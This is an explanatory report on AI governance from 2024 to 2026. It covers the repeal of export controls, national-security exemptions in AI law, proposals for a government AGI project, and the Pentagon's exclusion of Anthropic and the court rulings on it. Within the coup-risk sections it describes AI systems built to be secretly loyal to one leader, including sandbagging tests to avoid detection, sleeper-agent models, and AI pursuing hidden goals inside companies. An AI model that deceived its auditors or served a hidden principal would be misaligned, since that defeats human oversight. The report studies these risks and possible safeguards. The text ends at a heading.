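Nvidia attacked the rule as "sweeping overreach" that would stifle innovation. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have burdened companies, held back American innovation, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The under secretary in charge, Jeffery Kessler, told enforcement officials not to apply it while the Bureau prepared a formal repeal and a replacement.

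One legal commentary dates the rescission of the export rule to Trump's first days in office, probably by confusing the rule with Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump did repeal then. On 24 January, DLA Piper (2025) described the order as already repealed and the rule's future as uncertain. The firm even thought the two administrations might agree on keeping frontier models from foreign adversaries.

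The complaint about second-tier countries had some merit, given how the list divided the EU, but it was mainly about chips. The announcement did not mention the control on model weights, which the administration dropped along with the rest of the rule. This left a legal gap that became important in June 2026. The older limits on chips for China remained, and on the day of the announcement the Bureau issued guidance on the risks of letting people use American chips to train Chinese models.

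### How states exempted themselves

To protect supply chains, the Diffusion Rule let private companies receive chips for manufacturing and storage without a licence in most countries. It did not count a government-controlled company as private unless the US government controlled it.

Laws on the use of AI contain much larger exemptions. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so it covers private contractors as well as armies.

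The word "exclusively" is less strict than it looks. According to the Act's preamble, a company that sells a system for both civilian and military purposes must comply with the Act, but an intelligence service may buy that system and use it for national security without following the Act's rules on use. If the service later lends the system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use.

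The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3(2), a country need not apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". Those activities are still supposed to comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence.

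The European Court of Human Rights can hold European countries to the human rights condition, because people can bring cases against their governments there. The court has no authority over the United States or Israel, which also signed the convention.

In National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), signed on 24 October 2024, US President Biden directed the military and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier AI quickly. He also asked the AI Safety Institute to test at least two frontier models before their public release, if the developers agreed. The Trump administration later repealed the memorandum.

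A framework that accompanied NSM-25 banned some uses, such as removing human control from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. For other "high-impact" uses, agencies had to follow minimum practices such as testing the system and assessing its risks. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice for a particular use by finding in writing that following it would increase the risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

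The officer worked for the agency that wanted the waiver, and no court or outside body had to approve it. Still, an agency that skipped a safety test under NSM-25 needed a named official to give a written reason, which an investigator could later read. Agencies that are fully exempt from the EU's rules don't have to keep any such record.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Companies, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt. This exemption does not mention national security. An earlier draft of the measures had also covered research and development.

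The Chinese measures mainly control what the public can read, so a company can develop a dangerous model and use it internally without being subject to them. The EU's AI Act similarly excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the Council of Europe's convention excludes most research on systems not yet available for use. These exclusions gave developers a legal exemption in addition to the practical one they already had.

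### Secrecy, treaty limits and dual-use models

Governments defend the security exclusions partly on grounds of secrecy. The EU's Act requires developers of high-risk systems to keep technical files for inspectors and to register many systems in a database. If an intelligence service did the same, its targets might learn what it can detect. This is a good reason to keep the files from the public, but not from everyone outside the service. The Act itself puts police systems in a non-public part of the database, and in the United States the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy supervised far more sensitive programmes for three decades.

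The EU also has the defence that it lacks the power to regulate national security, which Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes "the sole responsibility of each Member State". Its legislators therefore could not have written a general code for intelligence agencies.

The treaty argument is weaker for private companies. In *Privacy International* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU law applied when a government ordered communications companies to pass customer data to its security agencies. By that reasoning, the EU could probably have kept some duties on companies that supply AI for national security, and the exemption, which applies "regardless of the type of entity", is broader than the treaty required. The treaty lets member states write their own rules for their security services, but the AI Act does not require them to.

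Critics of the exclusions object that frontier models are dual-use, meaning that the same model serves civilian and military purposes. For example, a city council could buy a model to draft letters, and a security service could buy the same one. The EU's AI Act bans the council from using it to score residents on their social behaviour and then treating them badly for unrelated reasons. The Act would not stop the security service from doing much the same thing if it claimed a national security purpose, though other laws might.

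The exclusion frees the developer from less of the Act. Article 2(3) refers to AI systems, but the Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. A company that sells a frontier model commercially in Europe still has those duties, even if an army is also a customer. The exclusion leaves a wider gap for a version built only for a security agency, which may have fewer safeguards than the public one. Outsiders may not know that such a version exists, and the agency using it usually also decides whether its purpose counts as national security.

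## Proposals for a state-led AI project and the case against trusting insiders (2024–2025)

The controls of 2022 to 2025 left American companies free to train any model they could afford in the United States. From mid-2024, some people argued that the state should run the most advanced AI development, or at least help a few companies secure it. Critics replied that the people who kept access could become more dangerous than spies and terrorists.

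Both sides were writing about systems that did not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at all kinds of intellectual work, and superintelligence would be far better than people at nearly all of it.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. In one of them, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the Pentagon might work with AI companies much as it does with Boeing, through a joint venture that they would join more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), rather than through outright nationalisation. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

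His first premise is that superintelligence could arrive by about 2030 and would determine who wins wars, so even a lead of a few months might matter. If so, building it is a defence project no matter who owns the company that builds it.

Aschenbrenner then argues that a private company cannot keep such a system from China. An intelligence service would make stealing the weights its top priority, and stopping it would require help from American intelligence agencies, strict vetting, constant monitoring and limits on researchers' freedom to leave. He thinks security alone makes a government project necessary. He also predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period ended in June 2026, but outsiders can't easily tell whether he was right,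 because neither China nor the labs would have much reason to disclose a theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claimed that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab already.

Aschenbrenner's third premise is that no chief executive or nonprofit board should have sole control of something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. He argues that courts, a legislature and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American state's power. AI companies' special governance structures, he writes, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He probably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

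Competing companies also have little reason to slow down for safety. A single project with a clear lead could delay a training run by three months if its test results looked worrying. Aschenbrenner expects such decisions to come too fast for ordinary regulation, though he isn't confident a government project would make them well.

His plan would exempt some outsiders. The state would keep the military uses, but companies could develop civilian ones once the most dangerous period had passed, as Boeing used bomber technology in its 707 airliner. Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO allies might join the project. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

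Aschenbrenner calls his main claim a prediction, not a recommendation, but he also calls a state-led AI project the only sane option. His prediction could come true even if the project is a bad idea.

Aschenbrenner warns that the head of a private AI company could overthrow the US government, and adds in a footnote that this person wouldn't need the employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. This is the weakest part of his case, because the same would be true of a government project. Generals who refuse illegal orders are a check only while orders have to pass through people. Aschenbrenner wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, which would help at the start, but he doesn't explain who could stop those officials later.

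### The commission that wanted a race

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal in its annual report of 19 November 2024. According to MeriTalk, the first of the report's 32 recommendations called for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give the programme national priority.

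The Commission's case depends on the value of being first. Commissioner Jacob Helberg argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the Commission's judgement that the US and China were "neck and neck", with the leader depending on the technology. That judgement is about emerging technologies in general, so it is weak evidence about AGI. Two months later, a White House official claimed a US lead of at least six months, which weakens the argument for racing but strengthens the one for guarding the weights, because a rival would gain more by stealing them.

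An AI race could shut companies out if the government took control of the supplies they need. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) looks at the Defense Production Act, which Biden used to make companies report training runs. The Act's literal wording also lets the President control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. If he directed most advanced chips to a government project, other companies could no longer train frontier models, even though no law would forbid them to. Experts disagree about how likely this is, and it is unclear whether a president could do it without Congress or the courts.

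### Keeping AI from terrorists without a monopoly

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) rejects the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI but still proposes extensive restrictions. Dan Hendrycks runs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) predicts that China would treat an American bid for superintelligence as a threat to its survival, whether the Americans kept control of the system or lost it. Satellites could easily find the data centre. China could then recruit insiders, have hackers degrade the training run or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese project. The paper calls this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction,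 and argues that it already restrains both countries.

Deterrence works less well on terrorists and small pariah states, which are harder to predict. The strategy therefore has a second part, nonproliferation, which limits what these groups can do. It assumes that attackers have the advantage in biological weapons and in hacking critical infrastructure. It also assumes that computing power largely determines how capable a model is, so controlling chips limits capabilities.

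The seller of a high-end AI chip would need a licence naming the buyer and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record could earn an exemption if they told the authorities every time they resold or moved a chip. Chips could also measure their location from signal delays and shut down if they crossed a prohibited border or missed a periodic authorisation.

Hendrycks and colleagues set a lower standard for securing model weights than Aschenbrenner does. They argue that keeping out a superpower's spies could take years. Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most US AI companies, and many other researchers would struggle to get a security clearance. Pushing all of these people out, they argue, would send their skills abroad. They want security good enough to stop terrorists from stealing the weights and to stop employees who might publish them out of conviction.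 They consider publication worse than theft by China because it would give the weights to terrorists, who are far more likely than a superpower to build a biological weapon. They want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as good as an expert virologist.

Ordinary users would face identity checks. A virologist could use a model's more dangerous capabilities after verification, while every safeguard would stay in place for a new anonymous account. Companies could also remove safeguards for enterprise customers. This seems too generous, since a large firm can employ careless or malicious people too. The government would test the safeguards, partly because much of the knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is classified, but developers would not need a licence to operate. In this view, good practice changes too quickly and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up,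 so legal liability for serious misuse should push companies to improve.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also treats deterrence as a possible alternative to a race, but expresses less confidence in it. Sabotage would probably slow AI progress without stopping it for good, and it could start a military conflict. If AI projects became hard to hack, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missiles, which would be very unstable. Aschenbrenner's plan makes this worse, because the better a government protects its project, the more violent a rival has to be to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and advise governments not to fortify their data centres.

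Hendrycks and colleagues also reject a voluntary halt, because armed forces want the abilities it would prohibit and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, proposed a treaty in 2025 that relies on verification instead of trust. Under its draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, prohibit research towards superintelligence and track chips to catch violations. People could keep using current AI applications, and smaller-scale work could continue. The limits depend on the kind of work, so even trusted insiders could not build a superintelligence. That makes sense if the fear is loss of control, though both governments would have to enforce the rule on themselves.

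### How privileged access could lead to a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, extends Aschenbrenner's worry about chief executives to presidents, generals and the heads of government projects. It considers AI systems that are better than the top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, which no model was in April 2025. Its argument applies even if the AI is perfectly obedient.

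#### Exclusive access

By April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had topped the leaderboard of GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of frontier projects to shrink further as training costs rise. The first company to automate AI research might also pull far ahead of the others, and a government might merge the remaining projects to protect their secrets.

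Access could also narrow inside each project. As unreleased models become more dangerous, a company has good reason to restrict which staff can use them, and once AI does most of the research, employees lose their practical reason for having access. But a chief executive could demand unmonitored access, for example to work faster or reduce legal risk, and a head of state could demand it on national security grounds. Employees would find either demand hard to refuse.

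This concentration would help a plotter even without robot soldiers. Coups often succeed because people believe they have already succeeded, and someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else could break into military communications and tell every officer that the rest of the army had joined. A president could use the same advantage more gradually, by finding legal loopholes, choosing which opponents to prosecute and winning elections with finely targeted messages.

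#### Hidden loyalties

An AI system could appear to serve its owners while secretly serving one person. Davidson and colleagues describe roughly this sequence:

1. A chief executive replaces the company's researchers with AI systems that obey him.
2. He orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him.
3. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successor.
4. The armed forces buy systems that these models designed, test them and find nothing wrong.
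5. He gives the order.

Researchers have already trained "sleeper agent" models that hide their aims until they can act on them. This shows the idea is possible in principle, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Davidson and colleagues think it would have been very difficult in 2025 to give a prominent model hidden aims without anyone noticing. The second step therefore depends on AI writing most of the code with little human review. The fourth step depends on the company knowing much more than the people who test its products. A secretly loyal model could help by deliberately doing badly in tests, so that outsiders underestimate it.

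#### Replacing the people who could refuse

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts have been rare in mature democracies, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. A coup leader has to win over enough of these soldiers, and robots that could fully replace them would remove that difficulty. The army would not need to be completely automated, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep the others from intervening.

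In one scenario that requires no secrecy, an army hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which should prevail when the two conflict. Civil servants can also act as a check by refusing or reporting an order, which an electoral commission staffed by obedient AI systems could not do. Strikes would also hurt a new regime less if AI could do the strikers' work.

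The three dangers can reinforce each other. In another invented scenario, Dr Nathan Reeves runs a US government project and replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon, so he makes all later systems secretly loyal to himself. Eventually he uses the army's robots to surround the White House. Screening for bad intentions would not have caught Reeves, because he begins with a motive that many safety researchers might share.

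The argument about exclusive access is the strongest of the three. It requires only a model powerful enough to be worth monopolising and a security restriction that exempts the people at the top, with no new technique for deceiving auditors. Hidden loyalties require many more things to go wrong at once, and several companies with similar models would have a good chance of catching each other's tampering.

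### Models that outsiders don't know about

A company can end up with exclusive access to advanced AI without any plan to seize power. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, describes the commercial reasons. A model that does AI research helps its developer build the next one faster. Selling access would help competitors, so the company might release less and use some of its best models only internally.

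Outsiders usually learn what a model can do when a company releases it. Without a release, a company could gain a great deal of economic or political power before lawmakers knew they needed to respond. Stix and colleagues treat this as one of two main threats. The other is an AI system that secretly pursues its own goals while the company relies on it to build its successors. They add that most of these concerns would remain if companies merged with a government project, so someone would still need to watch the insiders after nationalisation.

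They also reviewed more than 20 American and European laws and bills, and found that in most cases "deploy" could be read to include use inside a company. If courts accepted that reading, officials might need less new legislation than people assume. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026), however, finds that developers' duties still begin mainly when they release a system. It also argues that no single check is enough for an AI system that can call on other AI systems, change the code they depend on and start training runs. A safety review on the first day might no longer apply to the system a month later.

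### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* compares a single Western project with several competing ones. Merging them would end the race between Western companies, but it might speed up the race with China, because the United States could pool its chips and China might respond by trying harder. A single project would probably be easier to defend, though how much easier is uncertain. It would also have no Western rivals, closer ties to the US government and less reason to share its models. Forethought finds the overall answer very unclear but tentatively guesses that centralising would be bad, because it would concentrate power.

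The security case for a single project is fairly good. If four companies hold equally capable models, a spy can steal from the one with the weakest security, and each company adds more people who might leak secrets. But the government could help protect several companies, and a crash programme to beat China might employ as many people as the companies it replaced. If China stole from the only Western project, there might be no other project still ahead of China.

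A toy calculation shows that adding holders makes theft of the model more likely but also makes a plot by one holder more likely to be stopped. Suppose thieves have a 5 per cent chance of stealing the model from any one holder, and each of the other holders has a 50 per cent chance of noticing and stopping the plot. With *n* holders, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, and the chance that nobody stops the plot is 0.5ⁿ⁻¹. The percentages are arbitrary and serve only to illustrate the pattern.

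| Holders | Chance of at least one theft | Chance that no other holder stops a plot |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 100% |
| 2 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 19% | 13% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.2% |

Adding a second, third and fourth holder removes most of the danger from a plot. Adding six more reduces that danger only a little further and adds a lot of theft risk. A few holders therefore look better than one or many on these numbers, though someone who thinks even one theft would be catastrophic could still prefer a single holder.

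The calculation also assumes the holders are independent. Four companies that all obey the president are closer to one holder if the president is the plotter. The same is true if they all use one company's AI to check their code, because a hidden loyalty in that AI would weaken every check.

It also assumes that only someone who holds the weights can check another holder. This is the easiest assumption to drop, because an auditor can test a model on the developer's computers without taking the weights, and a legislator can read a record of who used the model without being able to run it. A government can therefore add checks without creating as many targets for theft. Auditors and legislators still learn secrets, and some of those may leak, but a leaked log does much less damage than leaked weights. So the trade-off between theft and oversight is real for copies of the weights but much weaker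 for information about how people use them.

Davidson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing coup risk with the risk that terrorists or foreign adversaries get dangerous capabilities. They most strongly oppose letting just one actor have a dangerous capability. It would be safer if nobody had it, provided nobody could get around the safeguards, since the first person to do so would be the only one with access.

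Foreign partners could be another check, because a US president cannot dismiss their governments. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively prefers a project run by a coalition of democracies, including the United States, to a US-only government project, regulated private companies or a UN-led project. It warns that such a coalition could make decisions slowly and badly, and could concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would.

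### Sharing, audits, logs and limits on officials

How widely to share a capability depends on what it does, according to Davidson and colleagues:

- Few people should have AI that can design new weapons, but several government bodies should oversee its development and use.
- People who secure critical systems should get advanced hacking abilities first, especially in AI projects and the armed forces. Several parties should watch that they repair the flaws they find and don't exploit them.
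- Employees and auditors should keep access to AI that can do AI research, because otherwise nobody outside the leadership could detect a sophisticated hidden loyalty.
- Strategic advice should be available widely. If public release would be too dangerous, then staff, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments should still have it.

Unlike the "differential access" proposed in *Asymmetry by Design*, this scheme sets a minimum number of people or offices with access, because restricting access to only one creates a new danger.

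An audit for hidden loyalties has to examine more than the finished model's behavior, because a model with a hidden loyalty may pass every test. Auditors would need access to the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally to the training code and its full change history, where a plotter might have left traces. Independent auditors would be best. If a company refused them full access, its own team could examine everything while outsiders examined less, but that team would work for the people it was investigating.

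As soon as training ends, a company could also calculate a short code from the weights, called a digital fingerprint, and store copies of the code in several safe places. Anyone could later recalculate the code to see whether somebody had changed the weights. This check would not catch a hidden loyalty that someone put in during training. In a single national project, the auditors might have to rely on the project's own AI tools, which could share that loyalty.

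Logs are meant to catch misuse by people who have legitimate access. Companies could limit access to models without safeguards to a system that records every use, or could require several people to approve each use. Reviewers would have to compare many sessions, because a single request to find a software flaw or plan a lobbying campaign may look harmless. Davidson and colleagues insist that security must hold even against senior executives, and suggest that AI systems alert outside bodies when someone asks for help with a coup. Those systems would need to distinguish requests for help with a real coup from requests for help with fiction about one.

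*AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends that a board and a separate team oversee a company's internal use of its models. Each employee's level of access would depend on need and possibly on having a security clearance. Before using a powerful new model internally, the company would describe its abilities and safety measures to cleared staff and government agencies. In return, the company might get energy supplies and help with security, which would give it a reason to cooperate even if no law required it to. But whoever grants a clearance could withdraw it from a critic, as happened to Oppenheimer.

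Davidson and colleagues also want limits on officials. They say government AI should not serve partisan interests, and no one person should command enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officers, and a court could veto unlawful ones. The armed forces should buy from several suppliers whose systems were not all designed by the same AI. More speculatively, a government might ban autonomous weapons from firing on its own citizens. If a government centralised AI development, legislative committees, the courts and ideally allied countries should oversee the project, and representatives of all the major parties should receive information about it.

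Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful leader could repeal many of these rules before trying to seize power. They think the rules would still help, because many people who might seize power would try only if it were easy. They are particularly hopeful about contracts, since a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own. But it could refuse those terms and buy from a competitor with looser ones, so a contractual limit on officials may last only as long as other suppliers insist on similar terms.

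## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the waivers from it (February 2026 onwards)

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main family of models, since 2024. They had agreed to Anthropic's terms, which barred using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. In late 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop both limits. Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier from some or all federal contract work on security grounds.

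### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Relations had been good until then, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Pentagon staff used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers with looser terms than the commercial product, and could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. The limits on surveillance and weapons were only contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

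In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand did not apply only to Anthropic.

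Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control lethal weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. A more reliable model could remove the objection to weapons, but the objection to surveillance would remain until Congress changed the law, because the Pentagon was offering to follow the same rules that Anthropic considered out of date.

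Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions, which would imply that the military needed a product from a company he was threatening to label a risk.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". In the same post he gave the first exemption to the Pentagon, which had asked for the ban, by saying that Anthropic would keep serving it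 for up to six months.

Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. In a staff memo later published by The Information, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, so the memo is weak evidence of what OpenAI's contract allows. The speed of the deal is better evidence of the limits of using contracts to restrain officials, since the Pentagon could still get a frontier model after one supplier refused.

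### Two statutes with different definitions

Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March under two statutes. The older, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, comes from a 2010 law meant to protect sensitive military computer systems from foreign tampering. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the two statutes' definitions differ.

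| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What did Hegseth have to find? | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same, and an "urgent national security interest" to justify acting at once |
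| What happened in court? | A judge set the designation aside on 27 August | An appeals court upheld it on 25 September |

Section 3252 also requires the Secretary to consult procurement officials and notify committees of Congress, and Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment by the department's intelligence under secretary. The section does not let the Secretary stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, as Hegseth had claimed to do in his post. The Pentagon's written order of 5 March was narrower than the post. It gave the department's offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

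Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the model might contain backdoors. He also wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On the morning of 4 March, a day after the formal designation, he wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft.

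### The rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March, challenging the § 3252 designation in San Francisco and the § 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier by lawful means. The government appealed but did not seek an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal.

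On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. It accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the judges calling this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They were more willing to accept that risk than to manage how the military bought AI during a war.

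Anthropic had told the California court that the full ban could cost it at least half of its defence-related revenue and billions of dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company, worried about the government's actions. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That suggests the surviving part of the ban had not done severe damage to the company, but Lin's injunction had blocked the wider part for almost eight months.

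Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. She also found the § 3252 designation arbitrary and outside the statute. The government admitted procedural errors, and nothing in its record showed which less intrusive measures it had considered. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some of its claims against individual agencies. (The ruling concerned the actions of February and March, not the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June, which some people also called retaliation.)

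The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. As quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage". He rejected the free-speech claim because, in the majority's view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. He also thought that prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards made the process fair enough.

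The two rulings left Trump's government-wide order blocked and the Pentagon's own exclusion in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request. On 18 November the government replied that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

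The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

### The vendor's veto

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander cannot depend on a supplier's permission. Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic offered this as flexibility, but an officer with minutes to act could reasonably see it as a veto. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei confirmed before the designation that the company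 did not object to that use.

This is a good reason not to put Claude in a weapon, and perhaps not to buy it at all. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could pick its supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another. The argument also applies to some contractors. On CNBC on 20 November, in remarks reproduced by Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael pointed out that the Pentagon's supply chain consists largely of weapons developers, who cannot use a product that forbids weapons development. However, he described the terms more broadly than the two limits in the court record.

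Concern about giving a vendor a veto cannot justify the rest of what Trump and Hegseth announced. Trump's order also covered the Department of Veterans Affairs and the federal housing finance regulator, neither of which operates weapons. Hegseth's post would have barred a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its accounting.

The two courts also treated the technical risk differently. In Lin's court, nobody disputed that a deployed Claude model does not change and that Anthropic cannot alter it or switch it off. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before using it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and relied instead on its lack of trust in Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit considered it enough that Anthropic trained the models and could in theory supply updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills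 Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The court also cited past refusals by Claude, though Anthropic had since resolved them.

Katsas's worry about the next version is reasonable, because tests can miss a refusal that appears only in unusual conditions. But every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If ordinary training counts as manipulation, the definition could cover all of these developers, and the designation depends mostly on whom the Secretary distrusts. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a related objection in her dissent. She did not believe Congress had intended to make contractors either agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a security threat.

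The government's arguments are also hard to reconcile. It told Lin that Anthropic might secretly build its moral views into a model whatever the contract said. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the risk, yet the D.C. Circuit accepted Anthropic's refusal to sign as the reason for the exclusion. Lin's explanation, that the government wanted to make an example of a critic, fits the sequence of events better. It also explains why Michael was still negotiating with a company he had just called an unacceptable threat.

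### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026, while both lawsuits were pending. It does not name Anthropic, but it turns the argument about vendors' vetoes into general policy for the military, the intelligence services and other national security agencies. Under Section 2(c), they must ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can block, disable or secretly modify an AI system that Americans depend on for their missions.

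Section 2(c) of the memorandum forbids the capability to interfere, and does not contain the phrase "all lawful uses". It might therefore permit a contractual promise that the supplier cannot enforce technically, but the memorandum leaves agencies to decide.

Section 3(b) of the memorandum requires agency heads, as far as the law permits, to direct the termination of contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. This includes a company's work as a subcontractor. Officials may terminate "for default", which treats the supplier as having broken the contract, or "for convenience", which needs no fault. The memorandum does not define a pattern or give the company a hearing. It also does not require the findings that the supply-chain statutes do, such as that no less intrusive measure is available.

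Besides addressing vetoes, the policies in section 2 require AI to be reliable and free of "ideological bias", so an official could invoke section 3(b) against a company whose models he considers politically slanted.

#### Who gets an exception

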